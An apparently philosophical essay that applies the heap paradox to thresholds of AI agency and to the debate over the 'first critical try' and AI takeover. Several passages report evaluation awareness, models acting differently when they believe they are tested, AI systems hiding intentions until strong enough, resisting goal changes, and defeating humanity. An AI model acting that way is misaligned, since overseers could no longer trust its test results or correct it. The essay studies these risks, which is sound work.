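# Vagueness and the Heap Paradox in Arguments about Thresholds of AI Agency

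## Vague words, the heap paradox and the first critical try

The heap paradox, or sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for "heap"), is an argument that moves from a plainly true claim to a plainly false one through steps that each look too small to matter. It relies on words that have no exact boundary, and mainly logicians and philosophers of language have studied it. Similar arguments arise wherever something changes gradually and people must decide where to draw a line, such as when an embryo becomes a person or which animals can suffer. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the question of how much independence turns a computer program into an agent, something that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Some of them expect AI systems to reach a point after which nobody could correct a mistake made in building them, and they want to know where that point lies.

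### The paradox

One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and neither do two or three. In general, it seems, a single grain never makes the difference between a heap and something less than a heap. But then adding grains one at a time would never produce a heap, even with the millionth grain, and a million grains certainly make one. The argument also works in reverse. Removing grains one at a time from a million would, by the same reasoning, leave a last grain that is still a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the reasoning appears to show both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does.

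Philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus, a member of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC, though nobody knows his purpose. The Sceptics later used it against the Stoics, who claimed to know things that the Sceptics thought nobody could know. The version called the forced march shows why it was useful in debate. A questioner adds one grain at a time and asks a speaker at each step whether the grains make a heap yet. The speaker must say no to one grain, and has no reason to change her answer at two or three. If she never changes it, she ends up denying that a million grains make a heap. If she does change it, the questioner can ask why that grain made the difference.

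An argument of this pattern is called a "sorites argument", whatever word it concerns. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes similar everyday cases, such as the unwelcome task that can always wait one more day and the dieter for whom one more chocolate never makes a difference worth caring about.

### Vague words

"Heap" and "bald" are vague predicates. A predicate is an expression that applies or fails to apply to a thing, and a vague one has clear cases, clear non-cases and no evident sharp boundary between them. A man with no hair is a clear case of "bald", and a man with thick hair is a clear non-case. Some men with thinning hair are borderline cases, to whom the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The range of borderline cases has no sharp edges either, just as nobody can say to the second when the twilight between day and night begins.

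An either-or word like "bald" usually has a graded basis, an underlying quantity that comes in degrees. For "bald" this is the number of hairs, along with their length and arrangement. A cut-off would be an exact point, such as 10,000 hairs, at which the word starts or stops applying. The way people use "bald" doesn't seem to supply one. People who know the word tend to accept that a very small difference, such as the loss of one hair, never changes whether it applies, and this rule excludes any cut-off. Following the philosopher Crispin Wright, writers on vagueness call this supposed rule tolerance. Each single use of it looks harmless, but the paradox comes from using it many times over. Theories of vagueness disagree mainly about whether the rule is true and, if it is not, what should replace it.

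In everyday speech "vague" also covers other faults, such as ambiguity, and an argument about where a line falls can go wrong by confusing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "child", which can mean either someone's offspring of any age or a young person. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended. If she meant "young person", there will still be borderline cases, and she can't remove them by declaration. She may announce that she will use "child" to mean "anyone under eighteen" for some special purpose, but intending that meaning doesn't change the ordinary word. Learning that a word is ambiguous also doesn't change one's beliefs. Someone who learns that "bachelor" can mean a male seal still believes that all bachelors, in the usual sense, are men. But if he learns that Martha is only a borderline case of "woman",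 because she is younger than she looks, he has reason to withdraw the claim that she is a woman.

Generality also differs from vagueness. "Child" is general because it covers both boys and girls, but that does not make its boundaries unclear. "Prime number" applies to infinitely many numbers and is still precise.

Plain ignorance is the hardest to tell apart from vagueness, because the two can feel the same. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, though people ask the question as if it had no answer. With other questions, better methods settle only some of the doubt. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can check whether his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres exceeds 30, then turn to charts of weight for height and other measures. The boy is a borderline case in the strict sense only if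 no possible inquiry would settle the question, and then the trouble seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in her instruments. (One school of philosophers holds that vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, of boundaries that exist but that nobody can find.) People who confuse ignorance with vagueness can waste effort on a question that has no answer or give up on one that has.

### Agency and situational awareness

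"Agent" has every one of these features. It is ambiguous even within computer science. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which arguably includes a thermostat. Under a much stricter 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, a system must take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Two people who argue over whether some program is an agent may just be using different definitions, and noticing this can end the argument.

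Here agency means a system's capacity to pursue goals through actions it selects itself, with little direction from outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a similar definition, which refers to goal-directed action that is "increasingly complex and impactful", across several domains, with "limited external control". "Little", "limited" and "increasingly" are words of degree, so these definitions remove the ambiguity but leave the vagueness. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, does not try to remove it. The survey found no widely accepted definition, so it loosely describes agentic systems as those that show certain properties "to some significant degree": they reach a goal without exact instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, act as if in pursuit of an objective, and plan over the long term. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse,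 and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, also notes a lack of consensus on how to define agency and autonomy, and treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional.

Agency is a more awkward case than baldness because it has several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on four: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of things it can do). For autonomy they adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, with six levels from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that does everything without oversight. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A Go-playing program, for example, may pursue a very hard goal but be unable to do anything except play Go. The same trained model may also have a very different profile once somebody connects it to tools. Kasirzadeh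 and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars.

A system that conducts a whole literature review by itself is a clear case of agency. In the example from *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), the system is given one broad research question, then searches for papers, filters what it finds and writes the summary. An image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" or "dog" and then stops is a clear non-case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity is not an agent if it has no goals or cannot influence an environment. The classifier has no goals and no such influence, unless "goal" and "influence" are interpreted very broadly.

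A chatbot without tools is a borderline case. The *Reliability Monitoring Framework* paper explicitly states that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 among four existing "agentic AI systems" that they profile. This disagreement may be partly over definitions, but I think it also arises because the chatbot really is in between.

A chatbot chooses its own words and can follow a long instruction to the end, but it affects the world only through a person who reads its answer and acts on it. More facts about the chatbot would not settle whether that amounts to "limited" outside control.

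A model has situational awareness when it knows what it is and what its circumstances are, such as whether someone is testing it, and uses that knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) collects some clear cases. While searching a text for information, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reasoned, unprompted, that it might be undergoing a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised transcripts of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and understood what they were for. A chess program is a clear non-case, because it computes a move from the position on the board and nothing in it registers whether the game is a trial run or a championship.

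The six language models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fall somewhere between clearly having evaluation awareness and clearly lacking it. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary users, based on the models' internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The activity therefore contains some information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. This is weaker than knowing that one is being tested, because a probe can pick up a difference in prompt style that the model never uses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that awareness of evaluation is better understood as a collection of partly related phenomena than as one property that a model has or lacks.

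### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time that AI systems could defeat humanity if misaligned, that is, if they pursued goals at odds with their makers' intentions, leaving no further attempt to correct the failure. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* appears on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, and Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems whose failures are survivable. But he argues that at some level of capability, a bad enough error would leave nobody to learn from it. The idea concerns how bad a failure would be and does not by itself make failure likely. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the expectation that success is needed on the first attempt has been waning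 in the field.

Nobody can find the first critical try by experiment, because an experiment showing that AI systems could defeat humanity would itself be the disaster. People therefore look for something easier to observe that might mark its beginning, and agency is an obvious candidate. A system that only answers questions needs a person to act on its suggestions, while one that chooses and performs long series of actions can do harm that no person ordered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker, which leaves fewer chances to catch an error.

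Situational awareness is also a candidate because it can limit what tests reveal. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching how people handle ten. A dishonest person can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that can judge its own position may behave well while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving, so its good record would be weak evidence of how it will behave later. There is some evidence that awareness of a test can alter behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

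Agency and situational awareness are both different from the power to defeat humanity. A warehouse robot, for example, may choose its own route without threatening anyone. But once we use either property to mark the dangerous point, asking when that point arrives means asking when a vague word begins to apply, which raises the heap paradox.

### Two inferences

The no-threshold inference is that AI systems become more agentic by small steps, so there is no meaningful threshold of agency to worry about. The arbitrary-line inference is that "agent" is a vague word, so any line between agents and other systems is arbitrary, and therefore either is worthless or can be drawn anywhere.

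The no-threshold inference starts from a claim about how AI systems change, and its conclusion would tend to reassure people. The arbitrary-line inference starts from a claim about a word and is used against stipulated lines. A stipulated line is an exact boundary that people set for a purpose when the word's meaning doesn't set one, as when a doctor treats a body mass index of 30 as the start of obesity. Someone can accept either inference without the other. Both can be tested by analysing the reasoning and by checking how it has held up in debates about embryos and animals, in experiments on human judgement, in measurements of AI systems and in the lines that laws and companies already draw.

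## The heap argument applied to AI agency

Imagine a row of 1,001 AI systems, M0 to M1000, each with slightly more agency than the one before. M0 is clearly not an agent. It is a text completer, like the one in a phone keyboard, that takes the start of a sentence, offers the next few words and stops. M1000 is clearly an agent. Given an instruction as loose as "set up a bicycle repair business and make it pay", it works unsupervised for a year, renting the premises, hiring the mechanics and replacing plans that fail.

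Each system in between improves on its predecessor in one small respect. It may run a few minutes longer without human help, follow an instruction that leaves out one more detail, or recover from one more kind of mistake. M300 might draft letters on request, M500 might plan a whole trip but ask before it pays for anything, and M700 might run a month-long project with a weekly check. Nobody has built such a row, and the numbers only mark the order.

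According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. The imaginary row meets these conditions by stipulation, but real systems may not.

### Three forms of the argument

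The simplest form is a chain of conditional statements:

- M0 is not an agent.
- If M0 is not an agent, then M1 is not an agent.
- If M1 is not an agent, then M2 is not an agent.
- And so on, up to: if M999 is not an agent, then M1000 is not an agent.
- Therefore M1000 is not an agent.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", and applies it a thousand times. Tolerance supports each conditional, because neighbours in the row barely differ.

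Another form packs the conditionals into one universal premise. Write N(n) for "Mn is not an agent":

- N(0).
- For every n from 0 to 999, if N(n) then N(n+1).
- Therefore N(n) for every n from 0 to 1000.

This is an argument by mathematical induction. Because the row is finite, the universal premise amounts to the thousand conditionals joined by "and".

The remaining form of the premise, that there is no n at which agency begins, is the closest to how people talk about gradual change. It means that there is no n for which N(n) is true and N(n+1) is false. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The universal premise is therefore false only if a non-agent somewhere in the row comes directly before an agent. The remaining form denies that this happens, so the two are equivalent.

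Classical logic also allows reasoning in the other direction. If M0 is not an agent and M1000 is, then the row contains a first agent, Mk, because any nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. Mk is not M0, so there is a system just before it, and that system is not an agent. This is the "line-drawing" version of the paradox. Its conclusion seems as hard to believe as the others, because it means that one of the thousand tiny improvements turned a non-agent into an agent.

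All three forms come from the same conflict. In classical logic, these statements cannot all be true: M0 is not an agent, M1000 is an agent, and there is no n at which agency begins. Most theories of vagueness keep the first two statements but differ on whether to reject the third or change the logic.

The logician George Boolos found a reason to reject the universal premise that does not depend on the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness illustrates it with the premise that a child who is n days old is still a child a day later. This premise implies the sensible conditional that someone who is a child at one day old is still a child at two days, but it also implies that they are still a child at 36,500 days, or about a hundred years. For the row of AI systems, the universal premise implies a conditional that hardly anyone would accept on its own, namely that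 if the phone keyboard is not an agent, then neither is the system that runs a business for a year.

The premise may seem innocent because people hear it as a loose generalisation, like "people have ten toes", which remains acceptable even though some people have eleven. "A small improvement doesn't turn a non-agent into an agent" is reasonable as a generalisation, but the argument needs it to hold at every one of a thousand steps. This explanation fits newcomers better than logic students, who learn to read the premise strictly and still face a paradox. In classical logic, rejecting it commits them to some step k at which one small improvement turns a non-agent into an agent, which is hard to believe.

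### Upward and downward

The argument can also start from the top of the row. M1000 is an agent. If a system is an agent, so is the slightly weaker system before it. Therefore M0, the phone keyboard, is an agent.

Both runs use the same premise, because "if Mn is not an agent, then Mn+1 is not" and "if Mn+1 is an agent, then Mn is" are contrapositives, which classical logic treats as equivalent. Tolerance by itself therefore implies only that the 1,001 systems are either all agents or all non-agents. Which conclusion the arguer reaches depends on whether they start from M0 or M1000, and the judgement about each end is about as secure as any judgement involving the word "agent" can be.

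People commonly play down AI agency by arguing that a highly independent system is still only autocomplete because it developed from autocomplete through small improvements. The same improvements would also support the claim that autocomplete was an agent all along, so they give no reason to prefer either claim.

A few philosophers have accepted the argument in one direction only. In 1979 Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler each proposed, in effect, that words such as "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. They avoid contradiction by denying the starting claim of the opposite run, that a million grains make a heap. Applied to the row, this would mean that M1000 is not an agent. But the conclusion would not be specific to AI, because small steps also connect a newborn baby to an adult, and by the same reasoning no adult is an agent either. Unger admitted that it is useful to talk as if there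 were children. It would presumably be just as useful to talk as if there were agents, and people would then have to decide at which system to start talking that way.

Someone might instead argue that M1000 is not an agent because no machine can have goals of its own. That is a substantial claim, but it doesn't depend on the small steps, since it would apply equally if M1000 had been built in a single step.

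### Four conclusions and a hidden premise

People draw four different conclusions from gradual change of this kind:

- None of the systems is an agent.
- All of them are agents.
- M0 and M1000 do not really differ.
- No threshold is worth looking for.

The upward run ends in "none" and the downward run in "all", but the small steps cannot establish either result. People instead conclude that M0 and M1000 do not really differ because nobody can point to the place where agency begins. They often conclude for the same reason that no threshold is worth looking for. Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* describes this error, also called the continuum fallacy, as having two forms. Because one thing shades into another with no natural place for a line, people infer either that the two do not differ or that one of them does not exist.

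The step from "no visible boundary" to "no real difference" depends on the premise, seldom stated, that a real distinction must have a sharp edge. Given that premise, the lack of a sharp edge between M0 and M1000 implies that there is no real distinction between them. The no-threshold inference depends on the same premise and on the assumption that only a sharp threshold would be worth finding.

The hidden premise fails for most distinctions people use. Some men are bald and others have thick hair, although no number of hairs separates them. Fallacy Files gives the example of living things, which differ from non-living things even though viruses are hard to place. Small differences can add up to a large one. M1 differs only slightly from M0, and M2 from M1, but M1000 can do a year's work that M0 cannot begin.

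The premise that a distinction without a sharp edge is unreal also undermines the argument that uses it, because "gradual" and "small" are vague words. If the premise were true, small steps would not really differ from large ones, and it would mean nothing to say that AI systems develop by small steps. The philosopher Gottlob Frege, who regarded vague words as defective, faced a similar difficulty. If "vague" is itself vague, he could not coherently use it to condemn other vague words.

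Still, the premise has a respectable origin in Frege, who held that for a proper concept it must be settled, for every object, whether the object falls under it. But as Richard Vulich points out, Frege's demand applied primarily to mathematical and logical concepts such as "number" and "equality". Frege's reason was that a theorem has to be definitely true or false, and a theorem containing an incompletely defined concept might be neither. Someone who wanted to prove a theorem about all agents would need a sharp definition for the same reason, but that reason doesn't apply to an engineer who wants to know whether M1000 calls for precautions that M0 does not.

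The premise has a stronger defence. A word that truly describes the world seems to need a point at which it stops applying. In *Vague Intensions*, the logician Beall sums up the resulting conflict: "Utility demands cutoffs; Tolerance prohibits cutoffs." If usefulness does demand cut-offs, the hidden premise is close to true. But the premise can also be used against the no-threshold inference. M0 and M1000 plainly differ, and if a real distinction must have a sharp edge, there is one somewhere in the row. Someone who accepts the premise must therefore either deny an obvious difference or accept a boundary that nobody can see. The premise does not favour the first option, and many logicians find the second easier to accept.

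Searching for the exact n at which the word "agent" starts to apply would probably be a waste of time, so a modest version of the claim that no threshold is worth looking for may well be right. Fallacy Files blames many endless philosophical debates on searches of this kind. But people can also give up on a question too early. After the physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the old question of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, many physicists stopped asking it, although it has an answer.

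An exact threshold may also exist in something other than the meaning of "agent". Suppose someone hangs weights from a rope, one gram at a time. "One more gram never breaks the rope" has the same form as "one more improvement never makes an agent", and the increase is just as gradual. But the rope eventually breaks, and the weight at which it breaks is worth knowing. The first critical try could have an exact threshold, like the rope's breaking, or a blurred one, like baldness, and the size of the steps does not settle which.

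### Where a line can go

The arbitrary-line inference starts from the true observation that nothing in the meaning of "agent" favours a line between M500 and M501 over one between M501 and M502. Similarly, someone who defines baldness as having 10,000 hairs or fewer can justify choosing 10,000 over 9,999 only by a preference for round numbers. So no line is uniquely right, though many may still be wrong.

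Suppose that M0 to M300 are clear non-agents and M700 to M1000 are clear agents. A line between non-agents and agents could go in any of the 1,000 gaps between neighbouring systems. A line before M300 would count some clear non-agents as agents, and a line after M700 would leave out some clear agents, so 600 gaps are ruled out and 400 remain. These figures are invented, and the real limits would be blurred because "clear case" is itself vague. But M10 is far from the blurred region, and a line there would misclassify hundreds of systems however vague "agent" is.

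Ordinary speakers treat vague words in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the sorites paradox describes a row of ballerinas aged from 60 down to 20. One competent speaker may stop calling them old at 33 and another at 32, and neither makes a mistake. Speakers have this freedom only in borderline cases, and one who stopped at 59 would not know how to use the word.

The inference is persuasive because it uses "arbitrary" in two senses. A line at M500 is arbitrary in the sense that it is no better than a line at M501, but that doesn't make it arbitrary in the sense that it is no better than a line at M10.

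We can judge a sharpened definition of a vague word by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of the word's established use it preserves. According to the entry on vagueness, a line through the borderline cases preserves more of that use than a line through the clear ones, though the best sharpening sometimes moves a clear case to the other side. A lawmaker might therefore stipulate a line at M200 as a safety margin and accept that the law will treat some clear non-agents as agents. She would have to justify that choice, which she wouldn't have to do if a line could go anywhere.

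A stipulated line can be useful even if it could just as well have fallen one place further along. People who call it worthless for that reason assume that only a uniquely right line is useful, which is the sharp-edge premise in another form. Fallacy Files recommends that people who cannot avoid a decision draw an arbitrary line in the grey zone, stick to it and not try to defend it against the charge of arbitrariness. This is sound advice about small shifts within the zone, but critics can still fairly object that a line falls outside the zone, or that its purpose favours one part of the zone over another.

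Sticking to the line matters because the heap argument can gradually shift it. If M500 is the last system allowed to operate without a licence, the maker of M501 can say that its system hardly differs from M500. If officials then exempt M501, the maker of M502 can make the same argument. The prediction that officials will give way is a claim about how people behave, so it differs from the continuum fallacy, which is a logical error. But people who believe there is no good place to stop may be less inclined to stop.

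### Whether the neighbours are close

The imaginary row is defined so that neighbouring systems differ very little in agency. Anyone who applies the argument to real AI systems has to show that the same is true of them. A small change in code can have a large effect. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's financial adviser can either recommend trades or carry them out, and a short change to its settings might be enough to switch it from one to the other. Tolerance applies only to very small differences, so it doesn't support a conditional that spans a change like this. The size of the steps between actual models has to be measured.

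It is also unclear who decides what counts as a small difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the notion of a marginal difference is partly psychological, or at least rests on intuition. One more minute of unsupervised operation may look trivial to a programmer but serious to the person whose job was to intervene during that minute.

There may also be gaps between real systems. Suppose that companies have built M400 and M650 and nothing in between. Lines at M450 and M600 then sort the existing systems the same way, so the choice between them makes no difference until someone builds a system between M450 and M600.

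### One scale or several

The row also assumes that agency forms a single scale, like a count of grains. But even for heaps, arrangement matters as well as number. *Multidimensional Vagueness* (2018), a conference abstract in the philosophy of language, points out that a large number of grains scattered over a football field is not a heap. Its main example is "healthy", which depends on factors such as heart rate, body weight and blood pressure. The heap argument can start from any of these factors. For example, if everything else stays fixed, one extra gram of body weight never makes a healthy person unhealthy.

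The word "agent" is vague in two ways. The first is vagueness of degree, which concerns how much of a quantity is enough, such as how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. The second is vagueness from combined criteria, which concerns which factors count, how much weight each has, and whether failure on one outweighs success on the rest. Suppose one system makes excellent plans that run for months but can act only by sending messages to one person, while another operates thousands of bank accounts in pursuit of very simple goals. Exact measurements of both would not show which is more of an agent. Similarly, two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other.

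Sometimes a case is hard to classify because a word's meaning is unsettled, rather than because the word depends on a quantity. It is unclear whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man decapitates him, because nobody had a reason to decide whether "decapitate" means removing a head or making a person headless. Similarly, if a person must approve each of an AI system's actions but approves them all unread, it is unclear whether the system acts under outside direction. To settle this, people would have to decide what direction consists of rather than measure it on a finer scale.

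Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They argue that nobody can list and weigh all the possible goals and environments without arbitrary choices. One model might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give it a very different score. They conclude that intelligence has neither a single scale nor a definitive threshold. Agency differs from intelligence because it includes independence from outside direction, but any single score for agency would face the same weighting problem.

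The linguist Timothy Grinsell has argued that combining several factors can even produce sudden jumps. He compares the factors to voters whose preferences must be combined, and applies a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. The theorem shows that no rule for combining preferences can have all three of these properties: small changes in the preferences never greatly change the result, every voter counts equally, and unanimous voters get what they want. Grinsell gives up the first property, so a small change in a person's cholesterol, for example, might greatly change their overall health. If he is right, tolerance is false at some steps for any word that combines criteria this way, and the heap argument about agency would lose its main premise.

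*Multidimensional Vagueness* reasonably objects that the factors in health don't count equally, because heart rate matters more than weight. They don't seem to count equally for agency either, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system with no goals is not an agent, whatever its other strengths. The abstract also objects that Grinsell's account would require ordinary speakers to be aware of these jumps. Sudden jumps remain possible, but the theorem doesn't establish them for agency.

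A threshold is normally a point on a scale, but the lack of a single scale does not support the no-threshold inference, because the two ends of the row can be compared without weighting the dimensions. M1000 exceeds M0 in autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and the range of things it can do, so it ranks higher however those dimensions are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the same kind of comparison when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

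Disagreement over weights matters for systems that are ahead on one dimension and behind on another, and for where to draw a line. One company might reach M1000 by giving its systems more tools first and longer tasks later, while another does the reverse. Both would pass through a grey area, but at different places. A line based only on how long a system can run unsupervised would cover the second company's systems early, but might not cover some of the first company's until they had been moving money for years.

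## How the argument appears in the debate over AI risk

The debate over AI risk concerns a series much like M0 to M1000, made up of the models companies have released and those they will build next. The exchange that bears most directly on the heap argument followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods.

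### A sequence with no clear point

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, responded to the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and in the discussion below it. He calls the book's viewpoint "binary" because it sharply separates current AI from superintelligence, and he thinks reality is much more continuous. He pictures a sequence of models, M1, M2 and so on, each more capable than the last, "with no clear one point where we reach AGI or ASI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and ASI means artificial superintelligence.

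His evidence is that capabilities have so far grown continuously, though exponentially. He adds that AI systems have a very different profile of skills from people, so they will pass the human level in different skills at different times.

Barak argues that if capability grows by small steps, people will see AI systems fail in limited ways long before any system could kill everyone, and they can find out which safety methods keep working as models grow. They would generalise from problems A1 through An to the next problem, An+1, and then do it again, rather than generalise from a model that gives away a drug recipe straight to one that could take over the world. He therefore expects "more than one chance to get it right" and rejects the near-total ban on AI development that the book proposes. He doesn't expect safety by default, since humanity could have many chances and fail at every one,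 with greater harm each time.

### The gap between Before and After

The book divides the development of AI into "Before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, and "After", when they would succeed if they tried. One of its authors, apparently Yudkowsky, defended this division in a comment under Barak's post. Barak's reply mentioned "your book", and he later referred to his "response to Eliezer". The comment's argument is that people can learn from failures Before, but the first failure After leaves nobody to learn from it. A smooth transition between the two, the comment adds, "does not change the need to generalize across them".

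MIRI takes the same position in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website. It writes there that its concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. MIRI's best guess is that machine intelligence has threshold effects, but it says its arguments do not depend on that guess. They rely instead on the many critical differences it expects between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to make failure irreversible.

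Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, treated a sudden, runaway jump in machine intelligence as essential to its argument. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that catastrophe would remain the most likely outcome even if capabilities grew relatively slowly, and that the book's story was deliberately written around AI systems that can't improve themselves much. In a comment replying to him, Collier conceded that she had put the point too strongly but maintained that the book's core premise requires a fairly radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. Harms is right that two conditions can differ greatly without a jump between them. Collier's objection would still succeed if slow progress gave people enough practice to get from one condition to the other safely, but she would have to show that it does.

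The book's online resources illustrate the gap with an example in which someone considers making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town, but this would be a poor test because the townspeople could still overpower him and he would never have the option of ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

Barak replied by describing the intermediate steps. AI systems now do short, well-defined coding tasks. Later "Bobs" might do the work of an intern, then of a junior and a senior employee, and one might eventually run a town, a province and a country. For the danger to stay hidden throughout, every generation would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. Barak grants that this is logically possible but considers it highly unlikely.

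### Conceptual and evidential continuity

"Progress is continuous" can mean two different things. The conceptual claim is that no sharp line separates weaker systems from dangerous ones, so they do not really differ. This is the continuum fallacy, which depends on the unstated premise that a real distinction needs a sharp edge. The evidential claim is that neighbouring systems differ so little that what people learn from one will hold for the next. This is a prediction about machines and tests, and it could be true or false whatever the word "agent" means.

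Barak makes the evidential claim. When a commenter pressed him on whether AI systems would ever be able to take over, he answered that if models deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly up to human extinction. He therefore accepts that the two ends of his sequence differ enormously. Another commenter said he appeared to be "straightforwardly accepting the need-to-generalize claim, and arguing for ability-to-generalize". That description is fair, so he does not commit the fallacy.

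Barak comes closer to the argument when he discusses the word "takeover", which he calls poorly defined. He writes that taking over the United States would presumably count, and that taking over North Korea, or a company whose power then grows, might. These are good borderline cases, but a failure that kills everyone is a clear case however they are classified, so the vagueness of "takeover" doesn't show that such a failure is impossible. Barak mainly uses the examples to support a different point, that AI systems could do harm of many sizes before the worst, and people could learn from the smaller harms.

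Diagnosing the sorites therefore refutes the conceptual claim but not the evidential one. Barak already agrees that many small changes add up to a large one, so pointing this out does not answer him. Nor does pointing out that people must generalise from Before to After, because they might generalise successfully. A commenter in the discussion gives the example that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

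Disagreement about continuity is much older than the book. *Continuity Assumptions*, an earlier essay, traces it to deep intuitions that come more from how people do mathematics than from particular observations of the world. Clever people can usually reinterpret new evidence to fit such intuitions. This may explain why Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made so little progress when they debated the matter in 2021, after years of discussion. It is also a reason to ask each side which observations would change its mind.

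Barak complains that the binary view is "anti empirical", because people who hold it could dismiss any encouraging result as evidence from Before. One commenter replied that they would be more hopeful if models almost never failed safety tests within their abilities, or if people fully understood the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards. The commenter added that this would probably not change the overall verdict, but it would count as evidence.

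### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability uses engineering and military disasters to discuss the evidential claim. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to the most likely reconstruction, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked gradually past a valve, collected in the feed lines for eleven months, and exploded suddenly when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics, but none of this reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

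Another of his main examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to need at least three days to cross it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to defeat France. Yudkowsky imagines a French official who argued beforehand that an invasion would be a continuous process, with one battalion crossing the border after another, so that France could learn as it went. The battalions did cross one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between them.

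The example shows that the evidential claim holds only if people can respond to one small step before the next arrives. One reader of the essay described the failure of this condition in terms of control theory, as a system that drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. Whether that happens depends on the size of the steps, how quickly they follow each other, and how long a repair takes.

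Many of the replies were about what Yudkowsky had been claiming all along. Christiano had earlier accused him of equivocating between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Yudkowsky rejects the second claim in the essay, where he grants that earlier probes and known physics brought the Mars Observer close to success.

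One reader argued that the disagreement must be about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that the essay gives no estimate of this. Another, who defended Yudkowsky, replied that he had always been asking whether people will learn enough, and compared his critics to someone who is asked whether a month's sales of paintings will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Both readers treat the dispute as one of degree. The Mars Observer shows that careful preparation can fall short, but it doesn't establish the odds for AI. Preparation was enough for the moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt after years of practice in safer conditions.

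### How small risks add up

A simple calculation shows why the quantities matter. Suppose that 1,000 steps separate today's models from the first that could defeat humanity, and that a safety method that works on one model has a probability of 0.999 of working on the next. If the steps are independent, the probability that the method works at every step is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A method with a thousand steps can be more likely than not to fail even if each step looks almost perfectly safe. If each step has a 0.9999 probability of succeeding, the whole method has a probability of about 0.90, and raising that to 0.99 takes roughly 0.99999 per step. In the heap argument, modus ponens preserves truth through any number of steps if every conditional is true. If the conditionals are only very probable, each one adds a little doubt, and after a thousand steps the doubt can be large.

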